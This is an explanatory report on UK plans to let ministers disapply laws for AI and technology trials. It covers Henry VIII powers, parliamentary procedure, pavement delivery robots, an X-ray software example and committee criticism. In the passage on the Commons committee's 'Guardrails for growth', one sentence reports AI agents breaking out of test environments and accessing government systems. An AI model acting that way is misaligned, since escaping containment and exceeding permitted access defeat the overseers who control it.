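# Powers to waive laws for AI trials and their effect on safety protections

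## What does it mean to waive a law for a trial?

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited arrangement in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates finance in the UK, opened an early and much-copied one for financial technology in 2016, and other governments have since adopted the idea for artificial intelligence. In many sandboxes the law stays the same. Officials explain the existing rules to a firm and watch how its product fares under them. Some governments are now taking or seeking powers to waive legal requirements for firms in a trial. They argue that many rules were written before machines could make decisions.

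*AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives a medical example. British radiation rules require an identifiable, registered health professional to take legal responsibility for each X-ray or CT scan, including reading the result. Software can flag an abnormality or draft a report, but it cannot be registered, so a hospital that let it read scans alone would break the law however accurate it was. The department suggested lifting requirements of this sort for supervised pilots, but this rule also determines who is responsible for a misread scan.

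### Who may change which law

In the UK, a minister cannot excuse a firm from a law just because they like its product. The reason goes back to the *Bill of Rights* of 1689. James II had claimed powers to suspend laws and to dispense with them, which meant excusing particular people from them. Parliament declared both practices illegal in the *Bill of Rights*, and section 2 makes a dispensation from any statute void unless that statute allows for one.

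Courts still apply the principle that the executive cannot dispense with laws without Parliament's consent. Dianne Pretty, who was terminally ill, asked the Director of Public Prosecutions to promise not to prosecute her husband if he helped her to die. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused her in 2001. According to a later judgment published by The National Archives, it did so because the principle prevents a prosecutor from promising immunity for a crime that nobody has yet committed. A waiver for an AI trial likewise needs a power in an Act of Parliament.

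An Act of Parliament, also called primary legislation, is law that both Houses normally debate and pass, and can amend line by line. Delegated legislation is law that ministers, or sometimes other bodies, make under a power given by an Act. It mostly takes the form of statutory instruments, with titles such as "Regulations" or "Order". According to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide by the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, it makes up most of the UK's general public law, largely because Parliament has no time to write and update so much technical detail. Courts can quash delegated legislation if the minister exceeded the power, but they cannot quash an Act. Regulators, who have less power than ministers, can rewrite their own guidance and can change binding rules where an Act lets them make such rules, but they cannot change Acts.

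Ministers usually cannot change them either. The exception is a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers amend, repeal or otherwise alter an Act by delegated legislation. UK Parliament's *Henry VIII clauses* explains that the name refers to the king's supposed liking for making law by proclamation. Some uses are harmless. After Parliament created the benefit called Universal Credit in 2012, for example, ministers used such a power to amend 18 earlier Acts so that they referred to the new benefit. Other uses change the law significantly. The Hansard Society's *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025) describes how ministers made supposedly "consequential" changes to the Illegal Migration Act 2023 in 2024 that effectively lifted a ban on considering the claims of a large group of asylum seekers.

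Disapplying a legal requirement means lifting it for certain people for a certain time without repealing it. A power to disapply part of an Act for a trial is a Henry VIII power because it changes the Act's effect, even though the text stays the same.

Parliament checks delegated legislation mainly through two procedures. Under the negative procedure, regulations stand unless either House rejects them within 40 days, and the Commons is not guaranteed a debate and vote in that time. About two-thirds of instruments use a form of this procedure in which the minister signs the regulations before showing them to Parliament. Under the affirmative procedure, the Commons and usually also the Lords must vote in favour. The minister normally lays a draft and waits four to six weeks for approval, and 20 to 25 per cent of instruments follow this route. In urgent cases the minister signs first, and the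 regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them, usually within 28 or 40 days.

With very few exceptions, members cannot amend the text under either procedure. They can only accept or reject it, and they almost never reject it. The Hansard Society counted 16 instruments rejected by Parliament between 1950 and June 2022, and the Commons last rejected one in 1979. A minister who promises parliamentary approval for a waiver is usually promising a vote of this kind.

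### A robot that the pavement law does not allow

Starship Technologies runs small delivery robots on the pavements of several English towns. Section 72 of the *Highway Act 1835* makes it an offence to wilfully drive a "carriage of any description" on a footpath beside a road. The penalty is a small fine, plus any damages.

Starship says its robots are "certainly not carriages", but concedes that the Act creates a grey area. The courts have read "carriage" broadly. Kingsley Napley's *Back to the future*, a law firm's note on hoverboards, reports that a court held a Segway to be a carriage, and that a few seconds on the footpath are enough for the offence. But a Segway has a rider, and it is less obvious that anyone "drives" a robot that steers itself.

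Besides the 1835 Act, motor vehicle law may also be an obstacle for delivery robots. Anthony Browne (2024), then a transport minister, wrote to an MP that the legal definition of a road includes the pavement and that he saw no reason why such robots would not count as vehicles designed for use on it. Lord Hendy (2025), a later minister in the department, took much the same view in a letter to a fellow peer, adding that no court had tested the question. If they are right, delivery robots are legally motor vehicles and are subject to the duties that apply to them.

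The transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026) stated in *Delivery Services*, a written parliamentary answer, that the government had approved no pavement robot operations anywhere in the UK. Robots nevertheless run in places including Sheffield, Leeds, Barnsley, Cambridge, Bristol and Milton Keynes, according to *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements*, an open letter from the pedestrian charity Living Streets. The letter complains that in at least one case nobody told the local authority beforehand.

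*How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026) reports a collision between a Starship robot and Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Starship says she moved into the robot's path and accuses Living Streets of selectively editing the video. Green replies that dropped kerbs are there for wheelchair users and that she cannot avoid using them.

Suppose that a firm wants to do this lawfully, and asks for help. It could get relief in three degrees.

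### The first degree: advice

In an advisory sandbox, officials explain how existing rules apply but don't change them. According to DSIT, most UK sandboxes are of this kind. The robot firm would describe its route and machine to the transport department, which would give an opinion on the law and perhaps some suggestions about speed or remote supervision. Officials give this advice in a letter, a meeting or a published code. They decide only what advice to give, since the courts have the final say on what the law means.

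The firm is still bound by every duty. The UK government's *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling* states that compliance does not guarantee immunity from liability, while failure to follow the code may count against a tester in court. Collecting permissions locally would not solve the problem either. In TransportXtra's *Legal barriers stand in the way of testing driverless vehicles government warned*, Ben Gardner of the law firm Pinsent Masons warns that a tester who gets the "lawful authority" the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires for driving off the road could still be committing the 1835 offence.

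Advice is very useful to a firm that has misread the rules or cannot find them, but this firm would mostly learn from it that its trial is probably illegal.

### The second degree: relaxing a rule, or not enforcing it

Here an authority excuses the firm from rules that the authority controls, or promises not to act on a breach. In British vehicle law, a vehicle special order does the first of these. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* describes it as an order under section 44 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 that allows a vehicle on the roads although it does not meet the legal requirements on construction, weight, equipment and use. The transport secretary holds the power, and the Vehicle Certification Agency issues the orders. The agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* identifies the rules as the construction and use regulations of 1986 and the lighting regulations of 1989.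 Ministers made both sets of regulations, and Parliament wrote the exemption into the 1988 Act, so the order passes the 1689 test that a statute must allow the dispensation.

An order could exempt the robot from standards written for cars, which a machine the size of a picnic box could not meet. It would not make the trial lawful, because section 72 of the 1835 Act contains no power to grant exemptions and a special order under a different Act does not affect it. Insurance, tax and licensing duties would still apply.

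Pinsent Masons considered two other ways around the ban using existing powers. If the authorities re-designated a stretch of pavement so that it was no longer legally a pavement, the ban would not apply there, but the operator would still have to meet the rules on tax, insurance, licensing and vehicle construction. An experimental order might allow a short trial, but the firm's lawyers could not tell how it would interact with the two Acts.

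The remaining option is a promise not to enforce the law. The police have limited time and can treat robots as a low priority. The present situation on English pavements looks like the result of such a decision, whether or not anyone made one. After the Pretty ruling, however, no official can guarantee in advance that a firm will escape prosecution. The firm's legal duty remains, the promise binds at most the body that made it, and a pedestrian injured by the robot can still sue. This gives the firm little security, and it is not obviously better for pedestrians, because the law that protects them is still in force but nobody is applying it.

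### The third degree: disapplying the law itself

A statutory sandbox modifies or suspends legislation itself for the participants. A minister makes regulations under a Henry VIII power, and the 1835 ban does not bind the firms in the trial while those regulations last. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a pamphlet for businesses, uses the term "regulatory sandbox" only for this degree. In its account, somebody identifies a law that stands in the way, the government legislates for a sandbox, and firms apply to join and agree the scope and safeguards of their tests. Monitoring and evaluation follow, and then a decision on whether to make the change permanent.

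Ministers want such a power in the planned Regulating for Growth Bill, and the robot is one of their examples. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) says local leaders would control the services in their area while national government made sure the vehicles were safe by design. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) says the powers will be ready to use in 2027.

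The regulations might provide that, for two years in four named towns, section 72 and the listed requirements for motor vehicles do not apply to a robot below a certain weight and speed if a licensed firm operates it. Under the affirmative procedure, each House would vote once, on the whole text. A regulator or a central government body would then choose the firms and write their licences, and Parliament would probably never see those choices or licences.

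The firm would still have to obey its licence and every law that the regulations left unchanged. DSIT proposed that those laws would be enforced as normal, and that consumers could still seek redress under consumer law, contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). The person on the pavement has bought nothing from the robot firm and has no contract with it, so only tort is likely to be much use to her.

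### Removing a duty and replacing it

A safety obligation is a binding legal duty meant to prevent physical, financial or other serious harm. Regulations that disapply one can either remove the duty entirely or replace it with a licence condition. For example, a ban on driving on the pavement might be replaced by a walking-pace speed limit, a duty to stop for wheelchairs and a requirement to have a human operator on call. Ministers tend to describe replacement when they defend these powers, and the difference is real. A condition can even protect people better than the original duty, because it is written for robots, whereas the 1835 Act was written with horses, sheep and carts in mind.

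A licence is still a different sort of law, because it binds one firm, while section 72 binds everybody. Anyone can read section 72, and a court imposes the penalty for breaking it. The body that wrote a licence usually polices it, and the heaviest penalty may be no more than an early end to the trial. An injured pedestrian may have no right to see the licence conditions or to sue if the firm breaks them.

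Whether a trial loosens the rules also depends on the baseline. The robot is banned on paper, but it has been running in Leeds and Milton Keynes without a licence or any national framework. A licensed trial is therefore looser than the law on paper but could well be stricter than current practice. The law on paper is the better baseline for judging a power to waive it, because the authorities could start enforcing that law tomorrow and a waiver would remove that option. A fair assessment must still mention current practice.

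Four tests help to tell erosion from mere change. A waiver erodes protection if it meets any one of them.

1. It removes a duty without an equivalent. What counts is the harm that the duty prevented, whatever the wording of its replacement. If the ban kept robots away from people who cannot see them or step aside, then a speed limit is an equivalent only if those people are about as safe as before.

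2. The duty becomes harder to enforce. A good condition in a licence may have a poor enforcer, for instance an office with few inspectors, or one whose job is also to make the trial a success. DSIT floated both a single lab that central government would run and a model in which an established regulator leads each sandbox, and on this test the choice between them is important.

3. Victims lose redress. If the robot is a motor vehicle, its operator needs insurance. Should the regulations lift that requirement for the trial and the licence say nothing about insurance, an injured pedestrian would keep her right to sue and might find that the start-up on the other side has no money.

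4. The change outlasts the trial without proper scrutiny. A permanence power is a power to turn a trial's temporary change into lasting law by delegated legislation. DSIT was considering one, and asked respondents whether a successful pilot would justify a quicker route than the existing legislative process. Proper scrutiny would mean at least that the results of the trial are public before the vote, and that somebody other than the firms and their sponsors has examined them. Where the law in question is an Act, it arguably also means giving Parliament the chance to amend the replacement, which the ordinary affirmative procedure does not do.

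## What powers are UK ministers seeking?

The UK government appears not to have introduced the Regulating for Growth Bill by early December 2026, and no draft seems to be public. Ministers have described the scheme several times, however, and most of it can be pieced together from their statements. The oldest description, from 2025, is the most detailed, but it predates the Bill's announcement and the government may have changed parts of the plan since.

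### From an AI lab to a general power

The plan initially focused on AI, and DSIT ran a call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026. The Lab would supervise AI products in any part of the economy where existing rules held them back. Near the end of the call for evidence, the department briefly said it was also exploring whether sandboxes might help with quantum technology, advanced connectivity and clean energy.

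In May 2026 the plan became part of the Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislation for a new session of Parliament. According to *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill* (Figueiredo, 2026), the Bill would create "sandboxing powers" across the economy and strengthen regulators' duty to promote growth. In the official notes to the speech, *The King's Speech 2026*, the Prime Minister's Office called the present system "frequently complex, risk averse, slow to adapt". Chris Carr, who spent three years on proposals for a more ambitious Regulators Bill, agrees with this description in Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill*.

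By July, AI had become one of several proposed uses for the power. In a pamphlet for businesses published on 8 July, the UK government said the power would let it "temporarily modify or disapply legislation" that blocks innovation and growth. It listed medicines and medical technology, autonomous shipping, and the AI Growth Lab, which would bring several regulators together to test AI products that cut across their remits. On 7 September the Chancellor, John Healey, promised to have the powers ready in 2027, and HM Treasury listed innovative treatments, delivery robots, defence technologies and autonomous vessels as possible uses. The Treasury described sandboxing as companies and regulators working together to test things in safe and controlled environments. That description would also fit an advisory sandbox, so a reader of the press release could easily miss that the Bill is about suspending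 laws.

The plan survived the change of prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham in the summer of 2026. It is less clear which department is now responsible for the Lab. The Treasury assigns the Bill to the business department, which has since added innovation and science to its title. But Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works from the Cabinet Office, according to the letterhead of a letter to a Commons committee (Narayan, 2026).

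Healey's timetable is tight. The Bill must pass both Houses, and ministers must then make regulations for each sandbox, which takes some weeks longer if both Houses have to approve them. The current session of Parliament began on 13 May 2026, and sessions usually last about a year. Bills that are unfinished when a session ends are lost, unless the Commons agrees to carry a government bill over, which it can do only while the bill is still in the House where it started (Ghazi, *What is Before Parliament?*, 2026). The end of the session may not matter much, because sessions vary in length and the last one ran for 21 months. The government was also still introducing big bills late in the autumn, including a European Partnership Bill on 26 November (Cabinet Office, *'Cutting Costs' Bill to make doing business with Europe cheaper and easier*, 2026). In any case, the Treasury's phrase "ready to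 deploy" could mean only that the Act is in force by the end of 2027, with no trial yet running.

### How a trial would run

In DSIT's radiology example, the radiation regulations require a registered professional to answer for each result. The invented trial below uses that example to illustrate the steps in the government's plans. A firm has software that reads chest X-rays and wants hospitals to use it without a radiologist checking every image.

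Parliament would first pass an Act allowing ministers to create individual sandboxes. DSIT wanted each one to cover a specific kind of innovation. Its examples were AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little human direction) in professional services, AI for planning assessments and autonomous robots in advanced manufacturing. A sandbox for chest X-rays would be about as narrow as these.

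Somebody then has to identify the law that stands in the way, but the government has not said who. It will probably often be a firm with a product to sell, since officials are already discussing the programme's design with industry.

Ministers would next make regulations that set up the sandbox and list the laws it changes. In our example, the regulations might, for 18 months, allow hospitals in the trial to use licensed software instead of a registered professional to interpret chest X-rays. If the Act requires a vote in Parliament, it would take place at this stage, before any firm has applied.

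The UK government says that small and large firms could apply if their idea has "a genuine element of innovation", and that each sandbox would have its own entry rules. DSIT also expected applications from global AI developers and public-sector innovators. An accepted firm would agree the scope of its test and the safeguards with whoever runs the sandbox, and would then receive a licence. For the X-ray software, the licence might require radiologists to reread one image in ten, require hospitals to report any missed cancer within a day, and forbid the firm to update the software without permission. Patients' safety would depend mostly on conditions like these, which officials would write after the vote, in negotiation with the firm.

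Once the trial starts with real patients, supervisors monitor it and can stop it, though the government has described this power in two ways. DSIT wanted the Lab to be able to end a pilot at any time. The July pamphlet describes an ability to pause or stop testing "if risks emerge". The difference may only be loose wording, but if the Act followed the second version, a firm might argue that the supervisors had found no new risk and so had no right to stop the trial. If a trial were stopped, the ordinary rule would apply again the next morning, and the hospital would need enough radiologists to go back to reading every image.

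After a trial is evaluated, the government would decide whether to change the law permanently. DSIT said it was considering a permanence power because participants would otherwise face a "cliff-edge", where a product could be lawful on the last day of a trial and unlawful the next, even if it had worked perfectly. In July the government wrote that it would "lay legislation" to make successful changes permanent. Ministers lay statutory instruments before Parliament but introduce bills, so the government probably still intends to use delegated legislation. DSIT added that some successful pilots might lead only to new guidance or a revised code of practice.

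A permanent change reaches much further than a trial. A trial licence binds only the firm that holds it, so its conditions would disappear with it unless ministers wrote them into the new regulations. A trial of image-reading software might produce excellent results in three hospitals with hand-picked staff and a radiologist rereading a tenth of the images. The permanent rule would then apply to every hospital and every company selling such software, including companies whose products nobody had tried. The government says the permanence power is meant to let tested ideas spread. But a good trial result reflects the trial's conditions as well as the product, and ministers could easily make the exemption permanent without keeping the conditions.

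### A central Lab or a lead regulator

DSIT offered two models for running the Lab and did not choose between them. In the first, a single government-run Lab would take applications from every sector and supervise the pilots itself. Regulators would sit on an Oversight Committee and help to design and monitor the pilots. Firms would have a single point of contact, and the Lab could draw on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, for its knowledge of where the technology is going. DSIT expected this model to be better at spotting innovation in new sectors and at supporting products that serve several sectors.

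Under the second model, an existing regulator would lead each sandbox, and several would form a consortium if a product fell under more than one of them. The X-ray software would need a consortium because, in England, the Care Quality Commission enforces the radiation rules in hospitals, while the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical software. DSIT thought this model better suited to heavily regulated sectors and to products that depend on regulators' expertise.

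The second model looks safer for patients at first, because the regulators already have inspectors and know what goes wrong in hospitals. A central Lab would belong to the same government that wants its trials to succeed, and it might well evaluate pilots it had set up itself. But DSIT said that some regulators had gaps in their AI skills, which the Lab would help to fill. Regulators would also face some pressure to deliver growth, because the same Bill would give them a stronger duty to promote it. According to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*, ministers would also be able to give them strategic steers on what growth means.

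John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former minister, argue in *Taming Leviathan* (2026) that many regulators struggle with new and disruptive business models. They propose a central UK Innovation Office, set up by statute, to oversee trials under modified rules in all sectors and to deliver reforms where the trials succeed. They also want "substantial staffing reductions" at regulators, together with more freedom to hire specialists. Adopting both proposals would make it hard to switch to regulator-led sandboxes for a long time, because regulators with far fewer staff would struggle to lead them.

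The July pamphlet is no help here, since bringing several regulators together could mean either a committee or a consortium.

### The government's case

The government mainly argues that much regulation assumes a person does the work. DSIT regards AI as the first technology that is truly autonomous and adaptive. Because AI can act on its own, it conflicts with rules that require a human, such as the radiation regulations. It can also change after launch, so it fits poorly with rules written for products that stay the same after sale. DSIT accepts that many rules neither name nor assume any technology and still work well.

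The second argument, from DSIT, is that regulatory reform takes years while AI products change in months. It says a trial would give ministers and regulators evidence from real use before they change the law for everyone. The UK government also cites complaints from businesses about high costs, long approvals before they can test anything, and regulators who disagree about what the rules mean. A firm that misreads the rules may pay a penalty or lose its reputation. The government has a point that critics of waivers sometimes overlook, because a legal trial with known conditions could be better for a cautious firm than legal uncertainty, which mostly rewards firms willing to take a chance.

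The Chancellor cited the microchipping of cats as an example of delay. HM Treasury says that 99 per cent of respondents to a 2019 call for evidence supported it, but that it still took nearly five years, two more consultations and legislation to bring it in by June 2024. The example illustrates slow government well, but it is a weak argument for a sandbox power because the microchipping rules put a new duty on cat owners and did not suspend any existing law. By the Treasury's account, much of the delay came from repeated consultation before the law changed, which ministers could shorten without any new power over Acts of Parliament.

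DSIT's other examples also vary in how much they need the Bill. Pavement robots have the clearest need, because an Act of 1835 blocks their use and ministers cannot amend it by themselves. But the government had already announced that it would pursue legislative reform for small delivery devices, and DSIT offered the Lab as a way to speed this up. In planning, DSIT accepted that a human must take the decision and suggested using AI for supporting work such as environmental impact assessments. It did not identify a planning law that the Lab would have to suspend.

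The radiology rules are delegated legislation, and ministers changed them as recently as 2024 so that AI could assist professionals. Changing them again may have become harder. The rules implement a European directive, and according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, ministers' powers under a 2023 Act to replace law inherited from the EU were due to expire on 23 June 2026, though ministers may have other powers they could use. In radiology, a sandbox would clearly add the option of lifting the rule for a few hospitals and observing the results while keeping it in force everywhere else, which is a better experiment than changing the law for the whole country.

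DSIT also makes an economic case. It says that only 21 per cent of UK businesses use AI, and that 60 per cent of businesses answering a recent call for evidence named regulation as a barrier. Businesses that answer such calls are unlikely to be typical, so the 60 per cent figure is probably too high for businesses in general. The department also cited striking benefits from sandboxes in finance and warned that competitors such as the EU, the United States and Singapore were moving in the same direction.

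In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed that AI must spread through the economy but warned that it will not if people do not trust it. The committee pointed to AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. On this view, a badly supervised trial could slow adoption by giving people a reason to avoid the product.

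### What ministers have not settled

The most important gap is the legal threshold a minister must meet before suspending a law. DSIT wrote of changing rules "if they are hindering AI adoption". The later wording refers to legislation that acts as a blocker to innovation and growth. Both tests are easy to meet, because any safety law that works will block something. A stricter Act could require the minister to be satisfied, on published evidence, that people would be about as safe during the trial as before it. The government does propose that an approach must prove safe and effective before a change becomes permanent, but it has not said what it would compare the product with. For X-rays the obvious standard is a radiologist, and DSIT expects some models to match or surpass human accuracy. A delivery robot has no obvious standard, and ministers might compare it with a van, a courier on foot,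 or a pavement without robots.

The parliamentary procedure is also undecided. DSIT promised "appropriate parliamentary scrutiny" for the power to make changes permanent and asked for views on how to scrutinise the temporary ones. That phrase could mean the affirmative procedure, but it does not commit ministers to any particular one. Public consultation is not guaranteed either. On the day Healey promised the sandbox powers, HM Treasury announced that ministers had been told public consultations are not always required. Unless the Act requires consultation, patients' groups might first hear of an X-ray sandbox when ministers lay the regulations.

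Nobody has given a maximum length for a trial. DSIT and the July pamphlet both describe the trials as "time-limited", but that could mean ten years, or six months that ministers could renew repeatedly. DSIT asked how long a sandbox should last. The published plans also do not mention a sunset clause on the power itself, so Parliament may have to ask for one.

DSIT said that legislation would specify which regulations the Lab could modify and set red lines that it could never cross, including safety provisions. The wording on red lines has since changed. If the Act itself lists the laws that ministers may modify, Parliament can remove items while the Bill is going through, which it could not do to a list in the regulations. DSIT's own examples are hard to reconcile with its red line on safety, because they are safety provisions on any ordinary reading. It described the radiation regulations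 as laws to protect patients, and it complained that carbon capture firms face barriers because the law classifies carbon dioxide as a hazardous product.

It is also unclear whether a permanent change would always need a trial first. Bacudo (2026) reported in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* that departments would gain powers to revise or repeal regulations they considered outdated or burdensome. The government's pamphlet mentions permanent change only as the result of a successful test. Bacudo may have left out that condition for brevity. If the report is literally right, ministers are seeking powers much wider than a sandbox and could make permanent changes without evidence from trials.

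The power may not apply in the same way across the UK. DSIT proposed that the Lab would cover reserved matters, which are decided in Westminster, and said it would work with the devolved administrations on the rest. Health services and planning, two of DSIT's main examples, are largely devolved. A trial in an English hospital might therefore need separate agreement to include a hospital in Glasgow or Cardiff.

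## What do parliamentary committees object to in such powers?

No parliamentary committee appears to have reported on the sandbox power itself, because ministers have not yet published a bill. But committees objected to three earlier attempts to let ministers suspend or rewrite Acts, in bills of 2006, 2013 and 2016, and two House of Lords committees have set out standards that they apply to any such power. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee (DPRRC) examines how much law-making power each bill gives to ministers. The Constitution Committee examines the constitutional effects of bills more broadly and has firm views on Henry VIII powers.

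### How the DPRRC judges a bill

In 1992 a Lords committee chaired by Earl Jellicoe noted "considerable disquiet" about wide and sometimes ill-defined powers that gave ministers unlimited discretion, according to a historical note in the DPRRC's *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023). The House set up a committee to examine such powers as an experiment and put it on a regular footing in 1994. Its ten members in 2024 included former Labour and Conservative ministers.

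The committee asks whether a bill gives ministers a power that Parliament ought to keep. If the power is acceptable, it asks whether Parliament would have enough say each time ministers used it, which is often a question of whether the negative or affirmative procedure should apply. It does not ask whether the policy is good. A member might think that software should read chest X-rays without a radiologist and still object to a bill that let a minister allow it by regulations.

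The department behind a bill sends the DPRRC a memorandum explaining each power, but the committee pays more attention to the bill's wording than to what ministers say they intend. For example, a 2024 bill to bring train operators back into public ownership let ministers repeal two of its own sections under the negative procedure. The department explained that they would do this only once the sections were obsolete. The DPRRC's *2nd Report of Session 2024–25* (2024) pointed out that the bill contained no such limit, told the House to ask why, and recommended the affirmative procedure if the limit stayed out. On this approach, DSIT's promise of a red line on safety will count for little unless it is written into the Bill.

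The DPRRC advises the House of Lords and cannot itself block, delay or amend legislation. Peers can propose amendments that carry out its recommendations, but ministers can refuse them, and the government's majority in the Commons can reverse a defeat in the Lords. The committee reports on a bill only when it reaches the Lords, so if the Regulating for Growth Bill starts in the Commons, MPs could finish their main work on it before the committee reports.

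### Skeleton bills and disguised legislation

The DPRRC's general criticism in *Democracy Denied?* (2021) was mainly of skeleton bills, which contain so little policy that ministers later decide through regulations what the law will be. The committee regards this as "an exceptional shift in power from Parliament to the executive", and in its guidance it accepts skeleton legislation only in the most exceptional circumstances. The department must then explain why no other approach was reasonable and what limits the power.

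The committee also objected to what it called disguised legislation, meaning guidance, codes and similar documents that have legal effects even though Parliament may never vote on them. Licences for AI trials could well qualify, since officials would write them after any vote in Parliament.

On the same day, the Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which examines regulations after ministers have laid them before Parliament, published a companion report, *Government by Diktat* (2021). The committee argued that power had been moving from Parliament to ministers for years and that Brexit and the pandemic had sped this up.

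That committee has since found a power that looks a lot like a waiver. Its *Twelfth Report* (2026) describes how the Home Secretary can change the way the Immigration Rules apply, with similar effects to changing the rules themselves. Parliament has no oversight of this, and the government does not have to tell it. The Home Office says an Act provides for the power, but the committee still wanted to know how Parliament could challenge a particular use of it and why ministers needed an executive "override" in this area of law at all. Both questions would apply to a sandbox in which officials excuse named firms from a rule.

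### Standards for Henry VIII powers

*Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) collects the standards from what the committee wrote about particular bills and policies between 2017 and 2024. It is not a binding code. The sandbox plan fits poorly with several of the standards.

The committee treats Henry VIII powers as a departure from constitutional principle. A government that wants one should explain its specific purpose and how ministers will use it, and cannot rely solely on the need for speed and flexibility. DSIT's complaint about slow law reform would therefore not be enough on its own, but its argument about evidence from trials has a better chance.

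The committee also thinks that ministers should seek delegated powers only when they can clearly anticipate and define how they will use them. It objects to ministers seeking a power because the government has not yet made its policy decisions. This standard is hard to meet for a sandbox power that covers the whole economy, because ministers want it partly for products that have not been invented yet. They could reduce the problem by publishing draft regulations alongside the bill, as the committee also recommends. A draft for pavement robots and another for X-ray software would at least show peers what ministers had in mind.

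For broad powers, the committee expects the affirmative procedure and, in most cases, a sunset clause or some other limit. An Australian Senate committee goes further, expecting exemptions from Acts to expire within three years. Where UK ministers want to legislate in devolved areas, the bill should require them to consult the devolved administration or seek its consent, depending on how significant the power is.

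The hardest standard for the government to meet concerns permanent changes. The committee says ministers should not use delegated powers to change significant areas of policy, and that a bill should restrict broad powers to technical changes. Letting software replace a registered professional in every hospital would not be a technical change. Read strictly, the standard would let ministers make only small changes permanent, and the rest would need an Act.

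### A vote that ministers almost always win

Ministers usually answer such criticism by offering an affirmative vote. The committees don't find this very reassuring, because Parliament rarely rejects regulations. Going by the Hansard Society's count, it rejects about one instrument every four and a half years, although ministers lay hundreds a year. In its *4th Report of Session 2024–25* (2024), the DPRRC described the choice between accepting and rejecting regulations as "firmly rooted in favour of acceptance".

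Parliament rarely rejects regulations, partly because the government has a majority in the Commons, where a small committee usually debates each set for 90 minutes at most. The government often has no majority in the Lords, but most peers think an unelected House should very rarely vote down regulations that the Commons supports.

An all-or-nothing vote also makes it hard to correct a detail. Suppose that ministers laid regulations for pavement robots that set a speed limit but did not require the robots to stop for wheelchairs. An MP who supported the robots but wanted that rule would have to approve the regulations without it or vote against allowing the robots at all. If the same text were in a bill, she could propose an amendment adding the rule, and the minister might accept it to avoid an argument. Under the affirmative procedure, she could only ask the minister to withdraw the regulations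 and lay a revised version.

### The Product Regulation and Metrology Bill

The best recent example of these arguments is the Product Regulation and Metrology Bill, which ministers introduced in the Lords on 4 September 2024. Metrology here means the law on weights and measures. Much of Britain's product safety law came from the EU, and ministers used to update it under a power in the European Communities Act 1972, which they lost with Brexit. The Bill was meant to replace that power.

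The Bill let ministers make regulations about the marketing and use of almost any physical product, with exceptions such as food, aircraft, medicines and medical devices. The regulations could be made to reduce risks, to ensure that products work efficiently or effectively, or to ensure that measuring devices are accurate. They could also create criminal offences and repeal parts of existing Acts, including the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Ministers could not use the Bill to excuse chosen firms from the law for a trial, but they defended it much as they now defend sandboxes, by pointing to the pace of new technology.

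On 15 October 2024 the DPRRC recommended removing six of the Bill's 14 clauses (1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9), which contained nearly everything important in it. The committee accepted that some product rules need frequent updating, but not that this justified leaving almost the whole system to regulations.

It also complained that the department had not identified the laws that ministers would be able to replace, so peers could not tell whether the Bill would move anything important from Acts into regulations. The department argued that most of the existing rules were already in regulations. The DPRRC had rejected the same argument over earlier bills, because the old power only let ministers implement EU law, whereas the new one let them make any product rules within its broad purposes.

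The third complaint was that the Bill did not require ministers to consult anyone, meet any criteria or satisfy any meaningful precondition. The committee noted that the 1987 Act's power to make safety regulations, which the Bill would replace, did require consultation.

Two ministers, Justin Madders and Lord Leong, gave evidence to the committee the next day. The DPRRC found the extra information helpful and recognised that the Bill had to delegate some powers, but remained "deeply concerned". It concluded that legislative power was shifting to the executive "to an unacceptable extent".

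Ministers refused to remove the clauses. In a letter printed in the committee's *6th Report of Session 2024–25* (2024), they said that existing product regulations run to over 2,500 pages and cover products ranging from toys and cosmetics to pressure equipment. They argued that any common core of rules put into an Act would be either unsuitable for some products or too vague to give legal certainty. They added that without the clauses nobody could amend the existing regulations. However, they admitted that the memorandum should have included more about how they meant to use the powers.

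This is a reasonable defence of detailed regulations, and the committee had never disputed the need for some. It doesn't explain why the Bill contained no duty to consult. The ministers wrote that the right amount of consultation depends on the circumstances. For chemicals in cosmetics, they said, a scientific advisory group considers the data and a full public consultation would be excessive. But a general duty to consult can easily allow for such differences, as the ministers soon showed.

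In February 2025 the government tabled amendments, which it explained in the Department for Business and Trade's *Supplementary Memorandum concerning the Delegated Powers in the Bill*. Ministers would have to consult "such persons as they consider appropriate" before making any regulations. Both Houses would have to approve the first regulations on online marketplaces, and the first to cover any new category of business. The Bill itself would repeal parts of the 1987 Act and of the Weights and Measures Act 1985, so ministers would choose only when the repeals took effect. This left two Henry VIII powers, over the old Acts on testing gun barrels and over the definition of an online marketplace.

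One amendment extended the powers by letting ministers amend existing product rules instead of having to revoke and replace them. The department called this technical but necessary.

The DPRRC responded to the changes in its *15th Report* on 21 February 2025, which MPs later quoted in the Commons. The committee welcomed the amendments but still considered this a skeleton bill (Westminster Brief's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] (First sitting)*) and was still "deeply concerned" (Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] (Second sitting) Debate* (2025)). On 13 May 2025 the opposition proposed deleting the subsection that created the main power over products (Hansard, the official record of debates, 2025), but the power remained in the bill.

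Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] Debate* includes a minister's reply that the DPRRC had criticised an earlier Act, which dealt with thousands of regulations, more harshly than this Bill, calling it "hyper-skeletal". The comparison is fair, but Parliament had passed that Act too, which shows that even the committee's strongest language can achieve little.

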